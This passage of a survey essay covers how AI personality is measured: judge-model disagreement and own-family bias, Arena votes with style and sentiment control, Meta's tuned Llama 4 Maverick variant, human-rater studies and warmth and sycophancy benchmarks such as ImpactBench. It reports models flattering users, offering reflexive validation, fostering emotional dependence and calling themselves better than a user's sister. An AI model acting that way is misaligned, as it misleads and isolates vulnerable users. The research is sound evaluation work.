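Judges also disagree about whether a response follows written rules. Zhang and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro check 5,000 responses from OpenAI models against OpenAI's full Model Spec. Claude flagged 48.1% as breaking the rules or ambiguous, o3 flagged 35.5% and Gemini 36.5%. Claude and o3 agreed on 67.5% of responses, Claude and Gemini on 72.4%, and o3 and Gemini on 76.8%.

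Fleiss' kappa, which extends Cohen's kappa to three or more raters, was 0.42. Pairs of judges agreed 72% of the time on average and would agree 52% of the time by chance, given how often they flag, so kappa is (0.72 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.42.

When Zhang and colleagues read the disputed cases, they found that most came from different readings of the rules rather than oversights. In one case, a parent asked for a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model being tested wrote one. The o3 judge accepted the answer because nothing in it was false, but Claude judged it inaccurate because it left out established science. In another case, a model gave a simplified example of how banks assess loans. Claude accepted it as educational, while o3 faulted it for lacking a disclaimer about financial advice. Claude flagged more responses overall but was not always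 the stricter judge.

o3 was checking its own responses and those of other OpenAI models, yet it flagged almost as many as Gemini, which gives little sign of favoritism. Claude's higher rate is harder to interpret. It could reflect a stricter reading of the rules or harshness towards a competitor, and a test with only OpenAI's responses can't separate the two.

The rule for combining verdicts mattered more than the choice of judge. A majority of judges flagged all five models' responses on 9.7% of the requests that divided OpenAI's models most. When a response counted as flagged if any one judge objected, the figure rose to 49.4%.

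### Preference for a judge's own output and family

Researchers have known since at least 2024 that judge models tend to prefer text they wrote themselves. *LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations* also reports that GPT-4 was much better than two weaker models at recognizing its own summaries. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) reports the same preference in every judge it tested, all of which handle images as well as text. The preference was relatively weak in GPT-4o and relatively strong in Gemini 2.5 Pro.

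For comparisons of families, the more relevant bias is a judge's bias towards models from its own family. Findeis and colleagues tested for it in their own scores. On politeness, for example, the Gemini judge scored the three Gemini models higher than the Claude judge did, by 0.40 on average. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.47 with the Gemini judge and −0.22 with the Claude judge. But the Gemini judge also scored the three GPT models, which belong to neither judge's family, higher by 0.30 on average, so only the remaining 0.10 is specific to Gemini.

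Averaged over all 40 traits, this remainder was just 0.025 for the Gemini models, and the corresponding figure for the Claude models was 0.016 in favor of the Claude judge's own family. But positive and negative values largely canceled out, and the average absolute value was 0.11 for Gemini and 0.07 for Claude.

The largest value, 0.54, was for "provides conclusions without full reasoning". That trait is hardly a compliment, so a Gemini judge that finds more of it in Gemini models is not flattering them. Findeis and colleagues treat self-preference as only a possible cause, because the two judges may understand a trait differently. The choice of judge could fully explain a difference of 0.1 between two families on one trait, but not the gap of more than 1.0 in bold and italic type between the Gemini models and the two later GPT versions.

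*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) studied judgments of overall quality instead of traits. It used four older open-weight families: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. A judge from each family compared every pair of the families' answers to each of 194 prompts, in both orders, making 9,312 judgments.

Awuni and colleagues tested whether judge models favor their own family by keeping the answers fixed and comparing the judges. Qwen's answers got 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the others, and Yi's got 49.7% from the Yi judge and 42.1% from the others, so both judges were biased by 7.6 percentage points. All four families showed the effect, which ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points and averaged 6.7. Comparing a single judge's support for each family is misleading because Qwen's answers also won more often with the other judges, and Yi's won less often.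 By that measure, the Qwen judge favors Qwen by 16 points and the Yi judge shows no preference for Yi.

Better answers don't seem to explain why judges favor text from their own family, because the effect remained after controlling for people's verdicts on the same pairs. Familiarity may explain part of it. Judges could predict their own family's text more easily, with each token (a word or part of a word) about twice as probable on average. Adding this predictability to the statistical model reduced the family effect by 61%. That does not prove that familiarity causes the bias, since something else could make a text both predictable and appealing to the judge.

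*CAREBench* (2026), a test of child-safety risks, found that judges had no strong tendency to pass responses from their own model family more often, except when Gemini 3.1 Pro judged alone. That model was also the least stable of the three judges and agreed least with people.

### Order, length and confident tone

Many judge models favor a response because of where it appears. When Awuni and colleagues swapped the order of two answers, the winner changed in 55.4% of pairs. The rate was 42.1% for the Qwen judge and 78.8% for the Gemma judge.

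Random error can't explain a rate as high as Gemma's 78.8%. If a judge has a fixed favorite in each pair but picks it only with probability p, its two verdicts differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 0.5. The order of the answers must therefore have driven many of Gemma's choices. If Gemma ignored the content altogether, it would have to pick the first answer about 88% of the time to produce that rate.

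Judges also tend to reward length. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) cites 2025 work by Ye and colleagues in which verbosity and sentiment influenced verdicts. As the previous section described, GPT-4-Turbo favored long answers more than human experts did in the MultiPref data. It also favored structured formatting more than they did (0.29 against 0.22 and 0.23 in two sets of expert votes), as well as formal language (0.17 against 0.10 and 0.11).

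A judge model's preference for long answers matters most when it has to pick the better response. The preference need not cause errors when the judge only has to pick the longer one. It can distort trait scores if it affects how the judge rates other qualities, for example by making a long answer seem more accurate or helpful.

The evidence on confident tone is weaker. The Gemini judge's ratings of confidence and factual correctness are linked, which may be partly because confident answers are in fact correct more often. But factual correctness is also the trait on which that judge agreed least with people. A proper test would be to rewrite the same answer in a confident and a hesitant tone and check whether the judge's accuracy rating changes.

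### What the remedies achieve

Showing each pair in both orders takes little extra effort and works well against position bias. Awuni and colleagues counted a pair as a tie if the winner changed with the order, so a judge that always picked the first answer would favor no family. This also discards any real preference in those pairs. The family effect was 6.7 points overall and 21.1 among pairs with a stable winner, but those pairs are a selected group, so the larger figure is not a better estimate. Findeis and colleagues instead showed each pair once in random order, which also prevents position from favoring one model overall but doesn't reveal how often the order decided the verdict.

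Using judges from several families reduces the influence of any one of them. Awuni and colleagues found that 18.5% of outcomes changed when they replaced a balanced panel with one in which a judge shared a family with one of the two candidates. A balanced panel isn't necessarily right, but it avoids this possible source of bias.

Large panels add less than their size suggests, because models make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, and checked their answers against the majority view of 100 people. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is

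n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, that gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18. Five judges were already worth 1.96. All nine were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent judges would have been expected to produce less than one such case.

The best single judge matched or beat the whole panel on each of three datasets, by up to 6.5 points. But the best judge varied, with Qwen3-32B leading on one dataset and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on another, and identifying it required the human labels. Kohli tested questions that have an accepted answer, while questions about tone often don't. Still, the panel was equivalent to only 2.0 independent votes when choosing the better response, a task closer to those used in studies of model personality.

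For traits, a second judge is more useful for checking the first judge's scores than for averaging with them. The two judges scored GPT-5.1-Chat's casual language at 0.03 and 0.63. The average, 0.33, is far from both scores, whereas reporting both shows readers that the result depends on the judge.

Asking the same judge several times helps a little. When Findeis and colleagues kept only the choices on which Gemini 2.5 Flash voted the same way every time, its agreement with people rose from 88% to 95%. Part of that gain probably came from discarding difficult pairs, since agreement on whether a trait applied did not improve on average. They decided that repeated voting wasn't worth three times the cost.

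Human checks on a sample help researchers choose a judge and decide how much weight to give it. GPT-4o-mini agreed with people only 37% of the time on whether the structured formatting trait applied, compared with 73% for Gemini 2.5 Flash under the same voting rule. This is one reason Findeis and colleagues chose the Gemini model. In *CAREBench*, a panel with calibrated weights agreed with people better than one that counted its three judges equally (κ = 0.50).

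Checking a judge model against people is only as reliable as the people's agreement with each other. Awuni and colleagues excluded one of three annotators, whose answers barely matched those of the other two. The remaining two gave the same verdict on overall quality in 66.5% of 400 comparisons. A sample of 100 pairs can show whether a judge recognizes the longer answer, but to test whether it recognizes the more confident one, researchers first need a definition of confidence that two people apply in the same way.

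## Blind comparisons by human raters

On the website Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, visitors read two answers to their own prompt and vote for the better one without knowing which models wrote them. They decide for themselves what "better" means. The votes show which answers people prefer, and further analysis also shows some of the ways models differ.

### How Arena turns votes into ratings

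Arena reveals the two models' names only after the vote and ignores any vote cast later, according to a company profile by Contrary Research. It then fits a Bradley–Terry model to all the votes at once. This gives each chatbot a strength, β, and sets the chance that A beats B at

P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

This is the Elo formula on another scale. A gap of 400 Elo points equals a difference in β of about 2.3.

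Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the site's rules as of April 2026, requires at least 1,000 votes before a model joins the leaderboard. Developers may choose a system prompt for the test, so a model can sound different on Arena than it does by default in the API.

A vote for the better response doesn't describe a model's personality, because it doesn't record why the rater preferred that response. The rater may have liked the tone, spotted an error in the other answer, or wanted the information in a table. A terse model that gets its facts right can have the same rating as a chatty one that makes mistakes.

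### Style control

In August 2024 the research group behind the site, LMSYS, tried to separate the two. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) starts from two puzzles: GPT-4o-mini ranked surprisingly high, and Claude ranked lower than people's experience of it suggested. The researchers added four terms to the rating model, for length, headings, bold type and lists:

P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

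Each z measures how much more of a feature A's answer has than B's, and each γ measures how much voters respond to that difference. If the answers have a and b tokens, z for length is a normalized version of (a − b) / (a + b). Dividing by the sum makes the difference relative to the answers' total length, so a 20-token difference gives a ratio of 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens.

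Length mattered most by far. Its coefficient was 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold type.

In an invented example, model A beats model B in 60% of votes, so the plain rating model puts their difference in strength at ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405, or 70 Elo points. Suppose A's answers are always longer, with a normalized difference of 1, but formatted the same way as B's. Length then accounts for 0.249 of the 0.405, leaving 0.156. With answers of equal length, A would win only 54% of the time, a lead of 27 Elo points.

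Votes on these two models alone couldn't show whether people prefer A or prefer long answers, so the estimate of γ has to come from votes on many models, including pairs in which the usually wordier model wrote less.

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) applies the same idea to a different group of voters. Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, runs a chat app that occasionally asks users to compare the model they are using with a hidden rival. Its rating model controls for length, formatting and loading time. These are some of the rank changes on the two leaderboards:

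| Leaderboard | Model | Rank without control | Rank with control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, August 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 |
| Arena, August 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 |
| Arena, August 2024 | GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 11 |
| Arena, August 2024 | Grok-2-mini | 6 | 18 |
| Showdown, September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Showdown, September 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Showdown, September 2025 | GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 |
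| Showdown, September 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 4 |
| Showdown, September 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 8 |

A model that falls under style control had been gaining votes from the length and formatting of its answers. The table is therefore indirect evidence about style, and it fits the judge models' results on Gemini's long, structured answers. Some Claude versions rose on each leaderboard, a year apart, which suggests they gained fewer votes from length and formatting than their rivals did. On Showdown, however, Claude Opus 4.1 stayed in second place, and the three Claude variants with extended thinking fell by one or two places. Those variants respond more slowly, and Showdown's users tended to prefer answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suspects people read a delay as a sign of careful thought.

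Style control can also overcorrect. On Showdown, answers 2,000 tokens longer than their rivals won 67% of the time, and answers 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. Some of the longer answers were presumably better because they explained more. LMSYS warns of this problem and gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which makes answers both longer and more often right. Only an experiment that varies length while keeping the content fixed could separate the effect of length from that of content.

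### Sentiment control

In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the method to tone. The researchers counted emojis and had Gemini 2.0 Flash sort each chatbot's tone into five categories, from very negative to very positive. They then added these features to the rating model alongside length and formatting.

Raters preferred a very positive answer to a neutral one 64% of the time and to a negative one 78% of the time. In the full model, however, the coefficient for a very positive tone was 0.029, about an eighth of the coefficient for length (0.238). The coefficient for emojis was −0.004, so emojis made almost no difference to votes after controlling for tone and length. With these controls, Grok 3 and the experimental Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking and Claude 3.7 rose.

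Very negative answers did surprisingly well, beating negative ones 65% of the time and neutral ones 54% of the time. Arena suggests that some users ask for harshness, for example by typing "Roast me". Accuracy may also have played a part. In the published examples, the "very negative" answer is correct that Egypt never crossed the Golden Gate Bridge, while the "negative" one gets a riddle about sisters wrong. Two examples prove little, but they show that answers grouped by tone can easily differ in accuracy too.

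### Which traits votes reward

Style control covers only features that researchers have thought to add. Findeis and colleagues looked more widely by comparing human votes with their judge's labels for 40 traits. They used 10,000 votes from Arena in 2024, 10,000 response pairs from MultiPref and about 8,000 conversations from PRISM. A positive strength means that people tended to prefer the response with more of the trait:

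| Trait | Arena | MultiPref | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wordier | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| More structured formatting | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| More examples | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| More factually correct | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| More confident statements | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Friendlier tone | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| More empathetic | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| More ethical considerations | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
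| Admits more uncertainty | −0.05 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| More avoidant tone | −0.07 | 0.00 | −0.06 |

All three groups favored longer answers, though not overwhelmingly. When the judge rated one answer as longer, Arena's voters chose it about 58% of the time and MultiPref's raters about 68%. Raters in MultiPref and PRISM somewhat favored friendliness and empathy, but Arena's voters showed almost no such preference. The row for factual correctness is the least certain because the judge often disagreed with people about which answer was more correct.

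Arena's voters and MultiPref's raters had opposite preferences on a few rare traits. Arena's voters chose the more offensive answer 87% of the time, compared with 15% for MultiPref's raters. They chose the answer that refused more about 13% of the time, compared with 59% for MultiPref's raters. The prompts probably explain part of this. People on Arena write their own, so someone who asks for a rude joke presumably wants one, whereas MultiPref draws some of its prompts from a dataset built to test harmlessness. A model family that refuses often could therefore do badly on Arena and well in MultiPref.

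The type of rater mattered less than the dataset. MultiPref's experts rewarded length slightly less than its non-experts and GPT-4-Turbo did, but this gap is small compared with the differences between datasets. It is probably real, because two sets of votes from the same type of rater never differed by more than 0.02 on the traits compared.

### The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

A developer that knows what voters reward can build a model to suit them. When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, its announcement, quoted on the blog thezvi, advertised an Elo score of 1417 on LMArena. That score came from an "experimental chat version", not the version people could download.

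Users soon noticed that the two models behaved differently. The site published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's head-to-head comparisons, with prompts, answers and votes. Its answers were longer and more heavily formatted and often used emoticons, as The Decoder (2025) reported. The comparison by Findeis and colleagues found large gaps in many traits besides length and enthusiasm. These are the experimental version's scores relative to the public one:

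| Trait | Strength |
|---|---|
| Wordier | 0.97 |
| More bold and italic type | 0.96 |
| More enthusiastic | 0.95 |
| Engages more actively with the user | 0.95 |
| More personal pronouns | 0.94 |
| Compliments the user's question | 0.92 |
| Friendlier tone | 0.92 |
| More empathetic | 0.84 |
| More casual language | 0.83 |
| More formal language | −0.37 |

By comparison, no Gemini version in the same study scored above 0.74 for length relative to GPT-4o, a model from another company.

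The site's operators said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Meta replied that it experimented with many versions and that this one was optimized for chat. According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, the rules did not specifically forbid customized versions, and Meta had correctly labeled the model as experimental on the site. But Meta didn't point out that the results did not apply to the model people could download.

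The operators then tested the public version. It ranked below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, according to Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. The article also quotes a user's post placing the model 32nd.

The experimental model fell once the researchers controlled for style and sentiment, so style clearly helped it. Most of the extra votes may have come from length and formatting, whose effects in the 2024 votes were far stronger than those of enthusiasm (0.03) and compliments (0.02). The two versions may also have differed in accuracy, and outsiders can no longer test the experimental one.

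Arena has since tightened its rules. If a developer releases a different model from the one it tested, Arena removes the score until it can test the released model. It treats votes cast before a release as preliminary. Arena still lets developers test several anonymous variants before making a model public, so they can pick the personality that voters like best. A high rating may partly reflect that choice.

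### Asking people about style and personality

Researchers can learn more from raters by asking them several questions. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) did this in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, a study of 28 models with 23,404 participants in the United States and Britain. They work for Prolific, a company that recruits paid study participants, and call their project HUMAINE.

Each participant chose a topic and chatted with two anonymous models side by side for at least three turns, sending every message to both. The participant then picked a winner, or called a tie, for task performance, communication style, how smoothly the conversation flowed, trust and safety, and overall quality. Communication style included language, tone, personality and a suitable level of detail.

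Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall in HUMAINE. It had also been first on Showdown before style control moved it to fourth, and HUMAINE's rating model doesn't adjust for length, so long answers may have helped it here too. Grok 3 ranked second for task performance but eighth for communication style, a difference that a single overall vote would have hidden. The paper's results section ranks Gemini 2.5 Pro first on all five questions, but its discussion contradicts this by ranking a version of DeepSeek-V3 first for communication style.

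Participants called a tie in 10% of comparisons for overall quality but in 65% for trust and safety. Petrova and colleagues suggest that everyday conversations rarely test a model's ethics. Most people chatted about topics such as health, sport and cooking, which may give them no reason to trust one model more than the other.

Raters asked which model has the better communication style can choose the same winner for different reasons, one because it seems warm and another because it seems brisk. Surge AI, which sells human evaluations to AI companies, collected more detailed judgments after many users complained that GPT-5 was colder than GPT-4o. It paid 490 people to hold 850 conversations about subjects such as personal advice and venting. Each prompt went to both models, which were called "Model A" and "Model B" in random order. The raters then labeled each model for length, flattery,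 emotional intelligence and other qualities, and explained their labels in writing.

Raters preferred GPT-4o in 48% of conversations and GPT-5 in 43%, with 9% tied. If they had no preference between the models, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in eight, so this is not the clear preference Surge AI claims. The models differed more clearly in the labels raters gave their responses. Raters found some excessive flattery in 9% of GPT-4o's responses and 2% of GPT-5's. They marked more than half of each model's responses as robotic, though GPT-4o's less often. They also noticed that GPT-5 kept offering to do something next, which some found attentive and others formulaic.

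*Feedback Forensics* used a Gemini judge to compare models with the same two names, and its results matched the raters' on only one of these habits. GPT-5-Chat ended on a follow-up question much more often than GPT-4o (0.46). But the judge also rated GPT-5-Chat friendlier (0.26) and readier to compliment the user's question (0.20), which is nearly the opposite of what the raters reported. The conflict could come from the prompts, since Surge AI's were mostly personal, or from the versions, since *Feedback Forensics* used GPT-4o from November 2024 and Surge AI used the latest ChatGPT version in August 2025. The claim that GPT-5 is colder than GPT-4o therefore holds, at most, for one version of GPT-4o and one kind of conversation.

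*Two of the Three Biggest AI Chatbots Don’t Know Their Own Personality* is a smaller study by discprofiles.eu, a company that sells the DiSC workplace personality test. DiSC stands for dominance, influence, steadiness and conscientiousness. In July and August 2026, researchers gave 12 workplace writing tasks to the free versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini and collected 132 replies. Three DiSC consultants rated a sample of the replies without knowing which model had written each one.

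On a scale from 1 to 5, the consultants rated ChatGPT 3.6 for directness and Claude and Gemini 3.2 each. Of the DiSC styles, they assigned dominance to ChatGPT, influence to Gemini and conscientiousness to Claude. All three models had described themselves as mainly conscientious and steady, similar to the profile that models share on questionnaires. ChatGPT's replies had about half as many words as the others'. When a colleague criticized it bluntly, ChatGPT usually objected to the tone, while Claude and Gemini accommodated the critic at once.

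I put more weight on those habits than on the letters. The consultants chose the same letter in only 47% of paired comparisons, against 25% for random guessing, which gives a kappa of about 0.29. When rating directness, they differed by just over half a point on average, more than the 0.4-point gap between ChatGPT and the others. The company doesn't say how many replies the consultants read. It also has an interest in showing that its vocabulary reveals something about chatbots.

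### Can raters recognize the model?

A model's style can identify it even when its name is hidden. Findeis and colleagues cite work by Sun and colleagues in which responses often remained identifiable by model even after translation or rephrasing by another model. Those results don't measure how well people can identify models, but a regular user of GPT-4o might well recognize its emojis. On Showdown, users have just been talking to one of the two models, so they have a recent example of its style. Scale AI's rating model includes a term for any advantage this gives that model, which corrects for the average effect but doesn't make the comparison blind.

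According to VentureBeat, the anonymous developer of a popular website for comparing GPT-4o with GPT-5 instructed both models to answer briefly and without formatting, because otherwise "its too easy to see which one is which". This makes the models harder to identify but removes some of the personality the test was meant to compare. A slight majority of the people who posted their results preferred GPT-5, the reverse of Surge AI's result. This is weak evidence, because it comes only from people who chose to post and lacks vote totals.

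A better check would be to leave the answers unchanged and ask raters, after they vote, to guess which model wrote each one. Researchers could then see whether people who guessed correctly voted differently. Unblinded surveys have a larger problem. TechRadar's *Claude wins out in major user satisfaction survey, beating Gemini and ChatGPT* reports that YouGov found UK users more satisfied with Claude (56.2) than with Gemini (46.5) or ChatGPT (46.0), but respondents were rating brands they knew and had mostly chosen for themselves.

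### Whose taste the votes measure

Arena's voters choose to visit the site, and Showdown's voters already use Scale AI's app. Showdown's users have a median age of 31, and 89% have a college degree. HUMAINE instead recruited balanced groups by age, ethnicity and politics, then weighted the results to match census data.

Participants' preferences differed most by age. A model's rank in one age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but tenth among Britons aged 55 and over. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with older participants and ranked first among them in both countries. Older participants also rated more comparisons as ties (12.5%, compared with 9.7% for the youngest group).

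A leaderboard with mostly young voters would therefore have made Mistral's model look better, and Gemini's worse, than one with a representative sample of voters. HUMAINE itself covers only two countries and short text conversations. Its participants were paid to chat, so they may have cared less about the answers than someone with a real problem would.

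## Tests of warmth, empathy and flattery

People who bring a problem to a chatbot may want understanding, comfort and help, and a model can provide one without the others. In a test conversation published by Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, the MIT-led team behind ImpactBench, a simulated user had told their sister about stress at work and received unsolicited advice. Gemini 3.7 Flash recognized that the user was exhausted and responded sympathetically. When the user asked whether Gemini understood them better than their sister did, it first explained how an AI's responses differ from human understanding. After more pressure, it called itself a "much cleaner, more responsive outlet than a flawed human conversation", which gave the user a reason to prefer a chatbot to their sister.

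Researchers often use "empathy" or "emotional intelligence" to describe several qualities that require different tests. Questions with correct answers test whether a model can tell what someone feels. Raters, or a program that analyzes wording, can score how caring a reply sounds. Checking whether the reply helped the person requires following up with them, so most tests only measure behavior that experts expect to help or harm.

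### Knowing what someone feels

In a typical emotional-intelligence test, a model reads about a situation and identifies what a character feels. In an invented example, Maria warmly congratulates a friend on a promotion she had wanted herself, then goes home early. The model must choose whether she is proud, disappointed, bored or relieved. It can score the point by choosing "disappointed" without having to write a kind reply to Maria.

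*Affective Computing in the Era of Large Language Models* (2024) describes the early tests of this kind. SECEU is a standardized test that both people and models can take. EmoBench has 400 handwritten questions, in English and Chinese, about understanding emotions and applying that understanding. The questions in the first version of EQ-Bench are about dialogues that GPT-4 wrote, which may show feelings more plainly than real conversations do.

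A good score on a multiple-choice test of emotional intelligence doesn't guarantee a good conversation. *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a split between models' abilities to perceive emotions, reason about them and interact with people. This is probably because test questions make it clear that feelings matter and list the possible answers. In a conversation, a user who asks for help with a resignation letter may be upset without saying so, and the model has to notice. A ranking of model families by test scores therefore can't replace a ranking of how they treat people. Skill at reading feelings is also as useful for flattering people as for helping them.

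### Expressing care

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, define a model's warmth by its effect on users, as the degree to which its responses lead them to infer good intentions. To measure it, they used a program that analyzes wording. An earlier version of the study, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, explains that the program uses GPT-2, a small older language model, to estimate how likely a text is after different openings. In simplified form,

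warmth = ln P(text | "The friend said") − ln P(text | "The stranger said")

If a reply is four times as likely to come from a friend as from a stranger, according to GPT-2, the score is ln 4, or about 1.4. If it is equally likely to come from either, the score is 0. The researchers also had people rate responses, and the models trained to be warm did seem warmer to them. But the formula uses only the reply, so it would give a kind sentence the same score whether or not it suited the user's situation.

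*Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured something close to expressed care in eight models, the newest of which were Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 Scout. It compared the models' replies to 3,027 requests for personal advice with replies people had written. GPT-4o judged whether each reply offered emotional validation, meaning reassurance and empathy without criticism. The models offered it in 76% of cases and people in 22%. Of the eight models, the two from Mistral offered it least often.

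In one example, someone asked how to stop overthinking when people don't text back. GPT-4o said it was completely understandable to feel anxious. Another person, answering the same question, suggested remembering the times the asker had been too busy to reply. Raters of empathy would probably prefer GPT-4o's answer, but Cheng and colleagues count it towards flattery, so the same sentence can improve a model's score on one test and worsen it on another.

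The best evidence on expressed care in newer models is the friendliness scores in *Feedback Forensics*, where two judge models rated GPT-5.3-Chat slightly friendlier than Claude Opus 4.7. The scores come from ordinary prompts, and probably few of these were from people in distress, so they may not show which model is more comforting.

### How ImpactBench tests for help and harm

ImpactBench comes closer to testing whether a model benefits people. It takes 809 criteria from 26 sources. Of these, 460 test whether a model shows a desirable behavior, such as encouraging contact with other people. The other 349 test whether it avoids a harmful one, such as claiming to understand the user better than anyone else.

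For each of 809 criteria, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote three situations, and the researchers adapted each to a teenager and an adult. For each version, Claude Sonnet 5 played the user in a conversation of up to six turns with each of ten models. This produced 48,540 conversations (809 criteria × 3 situations × 2 age versions × 10 models). GPT-5.6 Luna read each one and decided whether the behavior had occurred.

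The simulated user has an ordinary goal, a hidden goal of making the model fail, and instructions for particular turns. In one example, a learner asks the model to choose between a design course and a programming course. On the third turn, the learner says enrollment is about to close. The test is whether the model still invites the learner to weigh the options. Every model faces the same pressure at the same point, but the simulated user adapts its wording to the model's replies.

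As described earlier, the models showed desirable behaviors more often (68.7%) than they avoided harmful ones (53.1%). Part of that gap may come from the scoring. A model may need to show a desirable behavior only once in a conversation, but it has to avoid a harmful one in every reply. If a model had a 10% chance of showing a harmful behavior in each of six replies, it would avoid that behavior for the whole conversation only 0.9⁶ ≈ 53% of the time.

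In one of the researchers' cases, a single reply decided the result. A simulated user was choosing between a secure job with few prospects and a better one in an expensive city far from family. GPT-5.6 Terra helped compare them, then gave in to demands for a definite answer and wrote "Turn down this offer." When the user questioned this, it admitted it had sounded too certain and went back to discussing the tradeoffs. The conversation still counted as a failure. That is reasonable for a test of whether a model ever takes over a decision, but it doesn't mean Terra was unhelpful throughout.

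### ImpactBench results by family

The table gives the percentage of conversations each model passed. The first two columns of figures count every conversation equally, while the third weights each source equally. The last column covers only the 12 harmful behaviors in a set on emotional dependence, such as expressing love for the user or undermining their other relationships.

| Model | Desirable behavior shown | Harm avoided | Harm avoided, sources weighted equally | Emotional dependence: harm avoided |
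|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 75.1 | 68.4 | 63.3 | 53 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.9 | 66.3 | 58.5 | 44 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.0 | 63.6 | 59.3 | 60 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 71.5 | 59.8 | 55.9 | 54 |
| Grok 4.6 | 70.5 | 64.3 | 58.6 | 40 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 68.5 | 49.9 | 48.0 | 50 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 67.8 | 50.5 | 47.1 | 26 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 63.4 | 38.7 | 32.6 | 7 |
| GLM-5.2 | 62.7 | 39.5 | 34.2 | 10 |
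| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 59.2 | 29.8 | 25.8 | 6 |

The models differ more in how well they avoid harm, so the choice of model matters more there. The GPT, Claude and Grok models avoided harm most often. Gemini 3.7 Flash was about level with Qwen3.8, an open-weight model, and well behind the other proprietary models. Model size doesn't explain the whole ranking, since Claude Opus 5 did worse than the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 on both overall measures.

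The ranking of the GPT and Claude models on avoiding harm depends on the weighting. When every conversation counts equally, both GPT models avoid harm more often than both Claude models. When every source counts equally, Claude Sonnet 5 rises from fourth to second and GPT-5.6 Luna falls from second to fourth. The ranking on desirable behavior is the same under both weightings.

Two sources, a Stanford list of potential harms from chatbots and a child-safety benchmark called KORA, supply 183 of the 349 harmful behaviors, so they make up more than half of the unweighted score. Weighting sources equally fixes this, but a source with one harmful behavior then counts as much as the Stanford list, which has 109. MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* says that the benchmark doesn't name a single best model. However, the benchmark's public "nutrition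 labels" show an overall grade, which is B− for GPT-5.6 Luna and C+ for Claude Sonnet 5.

The ranking changes again on emotional dependence, the topic closest to warmth. Claude Sonnet 5 did best, Gemini overtook Grok, and Claude Opus 5 moved slightly ahead of GPT-5.6 Terra. The last gap, 54% against 53%, is a difference of one conversation out of 72 per model. The gap between these models and Gemma, GLM and DeepSeek is far too large to be due to chance. Google makes both Gemma and Gemini, but Gemma scored 7% and Gemini 50%, so two families from one company can differ greatly.

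Nearly all the models shared some behaviors. They invited the user to keep talking in 98.3% of conversations, used pet names or terms of endearment in 86.7%, and gave excessive praise in 63.3%. Yet they did well at giving emotional support. On the criteria for mental and emotional health, they showed the desirable behavior 79.1% of the time and avoided the harmful one about 53% of the time.

Models gave emotional support free of signs of dependence, such as declarations of affection, 20 points less often to teenagers than to adults. Each criterion has only 30 conversations per age group, so that gap is six conversations. Across all the harmful behaviors, the models did 2.7 points better with teenagers.

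### How far to trust the ImpactBench scores

GPT-5.6 Luna judged all ten models, including itself, and the two GPT models came first on both overall measures. Luna may have favored its own family. Awuni and colleagues found an average own-family bias of 6.7 points, though with older models and a different kind of judgment. A bias of that size would more than account for the 2.7-point gap between Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 on avoiding harm, but not the 36-point gap between Luna and DeepSeek. Claude Sonnet 5 also played the simulated user in every conversation, including those that tested it, and it's hard to say whether that would raise or lower its score.

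The researchers checked the judge in three ways. They had it assess 240 conversations three times, and it gave the same verdict every time for 82.5% of them. Ten experts on the research team made 87 assessments of its verdicts. They agreed in 80.5% of these, disagreed in 6.9% and were unsure in the rest. Nineteen outside experts in fields such as psychology and communication reviewed conversations for 18 of the 809 criteria, and their majority verdict matched the judge's in 83.3% of cases, with a kappa of 0.667.

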